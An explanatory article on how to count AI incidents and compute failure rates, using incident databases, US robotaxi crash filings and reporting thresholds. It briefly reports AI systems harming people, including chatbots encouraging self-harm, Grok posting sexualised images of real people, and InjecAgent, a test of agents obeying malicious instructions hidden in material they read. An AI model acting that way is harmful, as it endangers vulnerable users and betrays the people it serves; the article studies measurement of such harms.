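# Counting AI failures: what is one incident, and what should it be divided by?

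## What a failure rate is made of

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. Road-safety researchers count crashes per million miles, and a chatbot company could count harmful replies per million conversations. For most kinds of artificial intelligence, nobody publishes such a rate. The public has lists of failures instead. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which human editors compile mainly from news stories, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which software compiles from the news.

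Journalists often turn the totals into trends. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Use of AI also grew enormously over those years, so the figures don't show whether the systems became more dangerous. A regulator who mistakes growth in use for growth in danger may restrict a system that is getting safer. An insurer without a rate can only guess at a premium or decline the coverage, as several large carriers have asked permission to do, Santoro notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026). A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know whether it fails less often, per use, than the older model or the people it would replace.

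Anyone who calculates a failure rate first has to choose a unit of analysis, which is whatever they count as one. It could be a crash, a crashed vehicle, a person harmed, a conversation, or one run of an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision). Public collections mostly count incidents. An incident is one bounded event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did, and incidents vary widely in scale. In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. It counted as one incident, and so did a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall and injured nobody, which was listed on the same page. A count of people harmed would be more than 20,000 for the scam and zero for the bus.

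The numerator is the number of failures, in whichever unit the analyst chose. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The denominator is the exposure figure the analyst divides by, and the available figure is often a poor measure of the opportunity that matters. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could use official mileage records for self-driving cars in California. They had nothing comparable for deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), so they used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

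The last part is the baseline, the failure rate that the analyst compares with the AI system's. It is usually the rate for people doing the same task. Santoro, a professor of management, gives the example of a hospital that measures perfectly how many patients do badly per AI-assisted decision. The hospital still cannot tell whether the AI caused any of those outcomes until it compares them with the outcomes of care that doctors gave unassisted.

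### From harms to reports

A harm enters a public count only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account. A raw count therefore mixes three quantities, which both Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to pull apart. Multiplying them gives an identity:

expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that someone reports a harm

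Suppose reports of some harm rise from 100 in one year to 200 in the next. Use of the system triples, from one million uses to three million, and the chance that someone reports a harm rises from 10% to 15%, perhaps because of newspaper coverage. In the first year, 100 reports at a 10% chance imply about 1,000 harms, or 1,000 per million uses. In the second, 200 reports at a 15% chance imply about 1,333 harms, or about 444 per million uses. Reports doubled while harm per use fell by about 56%. The same result comes from dividing the growth in reports by the growth in use times the growth in the chance of reporting, since 2 ÷ (3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44, which is the second year's harm per use as a fraction of the first's.

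Total harm still rose by a third in this example, and a hospital or a helpline would face that increase even though harm per use fell. Mengesha and colleagues call the combination of rising exposure and falling harm per use "mitigating", and they warn that absolute harm can still be large and growing. When both exposure and harm per use rise, they call it "escalating".

The 56% fall depends heavily on the reporting probability, which analysts seldom know. If it had stayed at 10%, the fall would have been 33%. If it had dropped to 5% because editors had lost interest, the same 200 reports would imply 4,000 harms, and harm per use would have risen by a third. A constant reporting probability cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, even if nobody knows its value, so Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. But attention to AI comes in waves, so the reporting probability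 may not stay constant. Abraham and colleagues tried to allow for this in their deepfake counts by adding Google search interest to the model.

The identity also assumes that each reported harm is counted once, however many articles describe it, so an analyst has to merge duplicates first. It further assumes that every report describes a real harm. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database's editors record public allegations of harm and do not rule on whether they are true. Some of the events may not have happened as described, and the formula has no term for those.

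### Where the counts come from

Counts of AI failures come from news-based databases, mandatory filings, company disclosures and tests. Each source leaves a different part of the identity unknown.

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. A human editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. In May 2026 the database's founder put its size at 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Mengesha and colleagues, writing at about the same time, found 1,460 incidents, which makes roughly four reports per incident. By mid-November the incident ID numbers had reached 1828, but the true count is probably a little lower because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate.

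How fast the AI Incident Database grows depends a good deal on what its editors have time to read. A mid-2026 table on its site credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and all anonymous contributors together with 156. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo, which is there because Atherton noticed election deepfakes in the country and worked backwards through the local press. He writes in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that such clusters should not be read as measures of how often harm occurred. Some of the 148 date from 2023 or earlier, so the totals for past years keep rising after people have quoted them. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days. With delays like that, any chart that runs up to the present will undercount incidents in the latest months.

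The OECD monitor is much larger and much less selective. It takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there in spring 2026. By about 10 November the combined total was roughly 18,935. The hazards dated that day included a forecast that AI might cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The monitor classified the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident. A numerator taken from the monitor should therefore exclude the hazards, and the remaining entries should be read before they are counted. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that is a rate per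 news story and doesn't measure failures relative to how much people use AI.

News-based databases cover a wide range of incidents and describe single cases in detail. The number of real harms they record is also a minimum for the true total. But they contain no exposure figures, and they miss almost all slow or private harms. The missing denominator is most misleading in rankings of companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both firms also run some of the world's most widely used AI products, and a count of incidents can't show how much of their totals comes from heavy use and how much from carelessness.

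Mandatory filings come closest to solving the problem, because a legal duty to report raises the probability that a covered event is reported towards one. California requires every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions, and publishes the miles those cars drive on their own, so the numerator and denominator describe the same fleet. Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies across the United States to report crashes involving driving automation. News coverage is a poor substitute because it yields few incidents. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. They compared that series with the California filings and concluded that statistical models built on news counts could inform a panel of experts but could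 not determine risk by themselves.

Outside road traffic, few laws require companies to report AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from companies behind high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California has a narrower law for a handful of frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting mandate anywhere as of May 2026. None of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports they receive, so the laws may be of little help to an outside analyst trying to calculate a rate.

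Companies hold most of the useful figures on chatbots and agents, and they choose when to release them. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure has a proper denominator, weekly active users, but it measures how often people in danger talk to ChatGPT. Measuring how often ChatGPT then makes matters worse would require data on its replies. Companies also set their own thresholds for what counts as an incident. The AI critic Marcus (2026) reports in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that in September 2026 the news site Axios put AI agent incidents at OpenAI and other developers in the tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. That is at least ten times the AI Incident Database's total for AI of every kind. The two totals are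 compatible because the Axios figure includes events that companies logged internally, while the database covers only those that became public.

In a test, the tester knows exactly how many attempts there were and how many failed. But the tester also picks the cases, so the failure rate may not carry over to ordinary use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, compared its records with InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The catalogue sorts failures into twelve kinds of deployment setting. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases fell into three of them, so a developer whose agent passed every case would learn nothing about the other nine.

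Most real estimates combine several of these sources, and Mengesha and colleagues grade the result by its weaker half, so a precise count of failures divided by a guessed denominator gets the same grade as the guess. A figure read directly from an authoritative record, such as crash filings, ranks highest, followed by a figure the analyst pieces together from partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree on one, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate.

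### Putting the question

Before collecting any numbers, the analyst has to write down what the rate is supposed to measure. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for this, which they modelled on the way doctors frame clinical questions. It has four slots (Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe, or SORT):

Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity for harm], how many [events] per [period]?

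The table fills it in for chatbots and for robotaxis, using Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, as the example. The chatbot wording follows the paper's case study, for which the paper also estimates figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Slot | Robotaxis | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Among Waymo vehicles | Among conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | that drive on public roads in Phoenix with no human driver inside, | in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, |
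| Risk event | how many crashes injure someone | in how many does the chatbot encourage self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them |
| Timeframe | per calendar year? | per calendar year? |

The first two slots determine the exposure, and the third determines the numerator. For the robotaxis, the natural denominator is the number of miles they drove in Phoenix without a driver. For the chatbots, it is the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm, which are a tiny fraction of all conversations. Dividing by all conversations would give a far smaller rate, which would fall whenever people had more conversations about unrelated topics such as recipes.

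The baseline for a failure rate comes from asking the same question about a different subject. Replacing "Waymo vehicles" with "human-driven cars" and removing the words about the missing driver turns the question into one about the human crash rate on the same roads. The chatbot question has no such obvious comparison. A person who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have called a helpline, told a friend or told nobody, and each would give a different baseline.

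People can ask several good questions about the same harm. A school might ask about teenagers and a regulator about conversations, and their answers will differ without either being wrong. But a question can be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help. A search of the incident databases for such cases would find few full matches and many near misses, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat many near misses as a sign that the question is too specific for the data, and suggest rewording it.

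## Deciding what counts as a failure

Even with a well-worded question, whoever does the counting needs an inclusion threshold, meaning the least serious event that goes into the numerator. For example, a count of crashes that injure someone depends on whether a sore neck is an injury and whether a car that rolls into a bumper at walking pace has crashed. Moving the threshold can change a failure rate by a large factor even if the system's behavior stays the same.

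Waymo publishes crash rates for its robotaxis at several levels of severity. The table gives four of these rates, all for the same fleet and 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The right-hand column converts each rate into a rough number of crashes.

| Threshold | Crashes per million driverless miles | Approximate number of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 180 |
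| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 80 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 13 or 14 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 3 |

A critic could quote the first rate and a company spokesman the last, and both would be right, though their figures would be about sixty times apart. The threshold can also reverse a ranking. Waymo's cars do worse in Los Angeles than in San Francisco when any injury counts (0.86 against 0.67 per million miles), but better when only serious injuries count (0.00 against 0.02). The difference in serious injuries comes from about two crashes.

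Many of the collisions Waymo reports to the federal regulator are less severe than any in the table. The company estimates from its sensor data that in 41% of them, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. This figure excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A rule that exempted collisions below the 1 mph threshold would cut the count by about two-fifths.

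### Crash-reporting rules

Outside analysts mostly use the threshold set by the reporting rule. California's was very low until 2026. The California Code of Regulations' section *Reporting Collisions* required companies testing self-driving cars to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that hurt someone or damaged property, even if the damage was only a scratch. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, though the damage threshold varies by state and was $300 in Arizona.

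The federal rule, the Standing General Order, also began low. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For the first four years companies had to report almost any contact that caused damage or injury, or allegedly did. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold from June 16, 2025. For fully automated cars there are now two tiers:

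- **Within five days:** crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- **Once a month:** other crashes that probably did more than $1,000 of damage. Cheaper ones count only if the automated car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved.

Under the second tier, whether a minor crash must be reported depends on which car did the hitting. An operator must report a crash if its robotaxi nudges the car in front at a traffic light and does $300 of damage, but not if the car behind nudges the robotaxi. The newer data therefore over-represents minor crashes in which the automated car hit something, and anyone who treats it as a sample of all contacts will blame the robotaxis too often.

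The new wording also seems to leave out some crashes with slight injuries. Suppose another car bumps a robotaxi, the damage is under $1,000, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. Neither tier covers that crash. Waymo still says on its safety page that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. If operators stop reporting such crashes, the any-injury rate will drop slightly even if the driving is no safer.

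California switched to the federal threshold on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies now send the state the same crash reports that they file with NHTSA, and the June 2025 criteria will stay in force in California even if the federal government rescinds its order, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Both series therefore have a break, the federal one in mid-2025 and the Californian one in 2026, so a fall in reported crashes across either date is not evidence that the cars became safer.

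*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined how many trivial events were reported under the older federal rule. The researchers read the written account of each crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates, then excluded events on private property, events in which a person had been driving, and events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total.

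Their figures also show how the threshold affects a comparison between companies. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ended driverless operation in October 2023.

| Threshold | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 crash involvements (these two companies' share) | 488 | 141 |
| A reasonable person would, or might, tell the police | 89 | 50 |
| A reasonable person would tell the police | 39 | 33 |

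Waymo has more than three times as many crashes as Cruise in the top row and only slightly more in the bottom one. A fair comparison would also need each fleet's mileage, but rates calculated from these counts would shift between rows in the same way. Teoh and colleagues sorted the crashes by judgement and checked the result against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Their judgement is clearly related to what happened, but many cases must be misclassified.

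### Disengagements and stalled cars

A threshold helps only if the event is a sign of danger. For years California also made companies report disengagements, the occasions during testing when a car left its self-driving mode, for instance because the test driver took over. The number of disengagements per test mile depends partly on when companies tell their drivers to take over, so it can mislead as a safety record. If two companies have identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and the other tells them to wait, the more careful company will report the worse rate.

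Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give further reasons why the reports could not rank companies. Each developer chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. They argue more broadly that data collected to monitor companies do not become a measure of relative safety just because they can be divided by something. They say the same of the federal crash reports, which don't include mileage. They want analysts to write an "evaluation contract" before making a comparison, stating the outcome, exposure, operating conditions and comparison group.

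That paper is an argument with no new measurements, but the California DMV reached the same view of disengagements. It abolished disengagement reports in its 2026 rules because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The industry had pressed for this, and companies have an obvious interest in reporting less, but the replacement reports are more closely tied to safety. When a test driver is on board, companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably, though they still have to decide which takeovers qualify.

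Hard braking, another of the new categories, takes less judgement to identify. It counts when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The DMV limited the category to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher, partly because a sudden stop is often the right response to a hazard. A high rate of hard braking could therefore result from poor anticipation or from many careless pedestrians.

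Crash counts have the opposite weakness and miss real harm. A driverless car that stalls in a junction and holds up an ambulance may cause a death without touching anything. Waymo says it counts a stopped car in its figures if another vehicle hits it, but if nothing does, the delay doesn't affect the crash rate. When two other vehicles collide while avoiding a stalled robotaxi, the federal order covers the crash if the robotaxi allegedly contributed. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its published comparison with human drivers, because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit. Excluding them is a fair way to match the two sets of records, but it makes the crash rate an incomplete measure of the harm robotaxis do.

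California's new rules fill part of this gap. Companies testing driverless cars must report the time and coordinates of each immobilization, when a car stops driving itself and gets stuck. They must also report monthly test mileage. If the DMV publishes both, outsiders can calculate immobilizations per million miles and compare that rate with the crash rate.

### AI involvement and near misses

The AI Incident Database can already record a blocked ambulance. Its editors' guide uses a robotaxi obstructing one as an example of an incident, with no collision needed. Atherton and McGregor have editors put five questions to each candidate:

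1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is there an identifiable AI system?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

The third question usually comes down to a "but-for" test, which an event passes if the particular harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. A scam that relies on a deepfake passes, even though the software did what its user wanted. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme fails if the cause was an ordinary mistake in access settings.

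Under federal crash rules, a company must report a qualifying crash if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact onward, whoever was at fault. The federal count therefore includes harm that happened while a machine was driving even if the machine did not help cause it, which the database would exclude. The federal approach is easier to defend for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, because police crash records also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

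For near misses, the database's editors look at what prevented the harm. If a robot swings about dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm because the intervention came from outside the system. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. A voice-cloning scam also counts if a bank employee stops the victim just before the transfer, but a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on does not.

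This rule is much more useful for counting dangerous situations than for counting malfunctions. Two robots could malfunction equally often, but only the one without an automatic cut-off would have incidents counted against it. The count also depends on luck, because a near harm is included only if a bystander steps in and a source then writes about it. Measuring how often the software itself goes wrong requires the developer's logs.

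Apart from near misses, the database's bar for inclusion is fairly low. A court filing that someone later corrected or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. Editors normally reject failed benchmark tests, routine outages and errors that never left a private draft. They look for a consequence that matters "beyond the bare fact of malfunction".

The OECD, by contrast, counts an event as an incident only if the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). A near miss does neither, so the OECD would class it as a hazard. The foiled voice-cloning scam is therefore an incident in one collection and a hazard in the other. Adding the OECD monitor's hazards to its incidents would have raised its spring 2026 total by 58%, though the hazards include forecasts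 as well as near misses.

A third collection, AIAAIC, includes "controversies" as well as incidents. On May 5, 2024 it held 905 entries, against the AI Incident Database's 657. One AIAAIC entry concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene judge that this falls outside the OECD's definition. Another concerned Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, which may or may not qualify, depending on the definition. Staffing and sources also affect these totals, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

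### Thresholds in law

Legislators have set their thresholds much higher. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses, and Mengesha and colleagues complain that it also excludes many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard.

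Where a report goes depends on the kind of AI. Under Article 73 of the Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities. Under Article 55, reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 applies to the companies that provide the models, but not to the businesses that deploy them. As of May 2026, no EU body was required to combine the two sets of reports, so even an official with access to one set might see only part of the numerator.

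According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state laws for frontier developers, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally meet the definitions in these state laws, though it would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database and might well count as a serious incident in the EU.

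These duties cover only incidents, so authorities would have to get usage figures for the denominator separately. The AI Act requires companies to monitor their systems once they are on the market, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar provision. But Mengesha and colleagues found that neither specifies how companies should analyse the data, so usage figures from two companies may not be comparable even if a regulator obtains both.

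High thresholds make sense for laws meant to trigger investigations, because a regulator can properly investigate ten disasters but not ten thousand complaints. They are nearly useless for estimating a rate, though. Most systems will have no qualifying incidents in most years, so the count would usually be zero for both a safe system and a moderately dangerous one.

### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold gives an analyst more data, so each event affects the rate less. Waymo's any-injury rate is based on about 180 crashes, so one more would raise it by about half a percent, while one more serious crash would raise the serious-injury rate, which is based on three, by a third. Minor events also accumulate quickly enough to give early warning of a fault. But counts of minor events depend more on what gets noticed and reported. A robotaxi's sensors can register a light touch that a human driver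 wouldn't notice or mention, so lowering the threshold makes robotaxi and human crash records harder to compare.

Serious outcomes are easier to compare because hardly anyone overlooks them, but counting them still depends on paperwork. Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

Airbag deployment is a good compromise for crashes between vehicles. A physical trigger sets it off, whether or not anyone is in the car or complains of pain. Empty cars are common in robotaxi fleets. Teoh and colleagues found nobody aboard in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. An injury count is lower partly because an empty car has no passengers to injure. But a collision with a pedestrian may injure the pedestrian badly without setting off an airbag, so an analyst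 interested in people on foot has to count injuries.

It is usually best to record events at a low threshold and compare systems at a higher one. Analysts can drop minor events later if each entry notes its severity, but they can't add events that were never recorded. NHTSA raised its threshold in 2025, which spared analysts a great deal of sorting. Teoh and colleagues welcomed the change because they had found it unsustainable to read every account by hand. However, some minor crashes are now permanently missing from the public record.

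Anyone who needs a federal series running through June 2025 can still build one from the serious tier, because the amendment did not change that tier's main criteria for fully automated cars: deaths, hospital trips, airbag deployments, tow-aways and the involvement of vulnerable road users. Applying the new $1,000 test to the older records would be much harder, because it requires an estimate of the damage and the written accounts tend to be vague about that. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep all or part of an account confidential, and nearly all the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had some text blacked out.

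The analyst should set the threshold before looking at the results, because a table like Waymo's includes a rate that could support almost any argument. Publishing rates for more than one threshold also helps. An engineer looking for a new fault will want to see scrapes and near misses. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should start with injuries and airbag deployments, and ask separately about stalled cars.

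## Turning reports into distinct events

After setting a threshold, an analyst has to work out how many separate events the documents describe. A newspaper, a regulator and a court may all write about the same crash, and two companies may each file a report on it. Counting duplicates makes the failure rate too high, and merging reports of different events makes it too low.

A workable procedure has five steps:

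1. Enter each document as a report, with separate fields for its publication date and the date of the event it describes.
2. Keep only the latest version of each document.
3. Look for reports that share an identifier, such as a case number, then for reports that agree on the date, place, system and people involved.
4. Read the possible matches and decide whether they describe one event.
5. Remove events that fall outside the question.

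Recording how many entries each step removed lets someone else check the count or redo it under a different rule.

### The AI Incident Database's rules

Most of the judgement goes into deciding whether two reports describe the same event. Under Atherton and McGregor's approach, the AI Incident Database's editors sort each new source by how it relates to existing incidents.

| Category | Test | Effect on the number of incidents |
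|---|---|---|
| Same event | The source describes an event already on file, even if it adds victims, corrected figures or legal consequences | None: the editor attaches it as another report |
| Variant | A different event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm | Usually none: the editor groups it under the first incident |
| Related incident | A different event that shares something important, such as an actor or a campaign, but fails the test for a variant | One more, with a link between the two records |
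| Issue | A hazard or concern with no specific harmful event | None: issues have their own list |

A lawsuit, recall, fine or apology usually belongs to the original event, because it responds to a harm that event caused. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is a second report on the same incident. Counting such responses separately would count the same harm more than once, and would make AI look more dangerous wherever people sue more often. Editors date an incident by when the harm occurred, and use a lawsuit's filing date only if they can't establish the date of the harm. But if a recall notice or class action reveals harms that nobody had recorded, it becomes the first report of a new incident.

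Variants exist mainly because editors have limited time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains the idea with the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none described a known misidentification of a Palestinian, so the reports stayed in the queue. The new "issue" category covers such reports. If every misidentification became public, each would be a separate harmful event involving the same system, cause and kind of victim. Writing up each one by hand would overwhelm the editors, so the paper proposes filing the repeats as numbered variants of the first.

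As a result, the number of incidents is closer to the number of known kinds of failure than to the number of failures. A chatbot could repeat a known mistake to ten thousand people without changing the total. The editors don't apply the rule evenly. They may give a repeat its own record if merging would hide different actors, places or consequences. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often have separate entries. Car crashes are therefore probably counted individually more often than chatbot errors are, which makes the database a poor basis for comparing the two.

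### Campaigns and other hard cases

Some harms come as a campaign, in which the same people use the same tools for one purpose over weeks or months. Atherton and McGregor let editors file a campaign as one incident. Editors may also create a second record for an event within the campaign if it has its own date, victim or consequence that people would want to look up. They are supposed to link the two records, and not to create a separate record for every post or image.

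The AI Incident Database has such a pair for Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posted sexualised images of real people on the social network X around the turn of 2026. *Incident 1329* covers the whole episode and has 28 reports. *Incident 1385* covers images of one woman, whom an immigration agent had shot dead in Minneapolis on January 7, and has one report. An editor's note on *Incident 1385* describes it as part of *Incident 1329*.

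Both records are useful to someone searching the database, but adding up the incidents counts the woman's case twice. An annual chart would put the single case in 2026 but the campaign in 2025, because the campaign's record has a December date. An analyst who wants a total has to count either campaigns or the events within them. Software that counts rows may miss the overlap because the editors explain it in a free-text note.

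Paeth and colleagues describe harms that are hard to count at either level. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped tax officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm can be said to have ended. The database has one record for all the families. Counting by family would better reflect the scale of the harm but need far more information than news reports usually contain.

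The way journalists report events also affects what the editors count as one incident. The database has broad records for Russian disinformation campaigns, but a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that event received enough coverage. When reporters combine many events in a single story, the editors often can't separate them. Official investigations cause the same problem, as with one record that covers a federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

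Harms are hardest to count when they have no identifiable victims. In one incident, YouTube reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed, so there is no obvious way to divide the incident into events.

### Merging US crash filings

Crash filings are easier to merge because companies fill in standard forms with identification numbers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) merged the reports on fully automated cars that companies filed under the Standing General Order from 2021 to August 2026.

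| Step | Entries left | Entries removed |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 | |
| Keep the latest version of each report | 3,336 | 437 |
| Keep those with the automation verifiably on | 3,253 | 83 |
| Drop parking lots | 3,031 | 222 |
| Merge filings about the same crash | 2,668 | 363 |
| Drop cases that the written account rules out | 2,450 | 218 |

Counting filings would give a total 54% higher than the number of crashes in scope. Of the 1,323 entries that Jang removed, 800 were old versions or duplicates and 523 were out of scope. For the last step, Jang used a language model to read the companies' accounts and apply the exclusions that Teoh and colleagues had made by hand, such as events that were hardly crashes. Jang dropped an event only if the account clearly showed that an exclusion applied.

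Two companies can be required to report the same crash. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on Cruise's cars, and Waymo and its contractor Transdev both filed reports on some of Waymo's. The form has a field called Same Incident ID for connecting such reports. Jang found that this field already linked 149 groups of Cruise and GM filings and 139 groups of Waymo and Transdev filings, although analysts commonly describe it as linking only a single company's filings.

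After matching on that field, Jang found five remaining pairs, or 0.19% of the 2,668 crashes, and confirmed them by reading the accounts, which cited each other's report numbers. This is good evidence that the five merges were right but weaker evidence that no duplicates remain, because filings that neither shared an ID nor mentioned each other would be much harder to find.

Unmerged duplicates would also distort comparisons between companies. There were 149 groups of double filings, and leaving them unmerged would roughly double Cruise's total of 141 in Teoh and colleagues' count, because its parent company also filed reports. Waymo's much larger total would rise by a smaller proportion, so Cruise would look worse by comparison.

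### The mix of crashes

Jang's list doesn't include mileage, so an analyst can't use it to calculate a crash rate, but can still use it to compare the types of crashes automated cars and human drivers have. Jang took the human figures from a national sample of police-reported crashes. Because that sample ends in 2024, the comparison covers only 828 automated-car crashes, 576 of them with no driver on board.

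Two kinds of crash made up a clearly smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The ranges come from trying several thresholds for which crashes are serious enough to compare with police records, and both differences held under all of them.

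A smaller share doesn't have to mean a lower rate. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and robotaxis have 200, and 20 in each group are single-vehicle crashes. Single-vehicle crashes then make up 20% of the human drivers' crashes and 10% of the robotaxis', but both groups have them at the same rate. The robotaxis' share is lower only because they have more crashes of other kinds.

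The single-vehicle result is the firmer of Jang's two findings. A language model assigned crash types from the written accounts and agreed with the form's coded fields in only 74% of the cases that could be checked. It found all 59 of the coded single-vehicle crashes and wrongly added some others, so correcting its errors would make the difference larger. The other finding concerns turns across another car's path, which the coded fields don't identify. The model would have to have missed more than half of these crashes to erase that difference, which seems unlikely, but a cross-check using only the coded fields was inconclusive.

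Even selecting the driverless crashes took some care, because Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. An analyst who kept only the "None" entries would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might mistake these for all of the industry's driverless crashes.

### Who hits whom

Road-safety researchers have a partial substitute for mileage called quasi-induced exposure, which Jang applied to rear-end crashes. It assumes that cars get hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they are on the road, so the number of times a fleet's cars are rear-ended can stand in for the fleet's exposure. Dividing the number of times the fleet's cars rear-end another vehicle by that number gives a measure of how prone they are to running into the car in front.

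For human drivers the ratio is 1.000, since every rear-end crash between two of them adds one driver who hit and one who was hit. For driverless cars it was 0.121, so they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.05 to 0.23. These figures cover only crashes with a deployed airbag, a tow, or an injury more serious than a complaint of pain. At Jang's other thresholds, the ratio for driverless cars was between 0.077 and 0.150.

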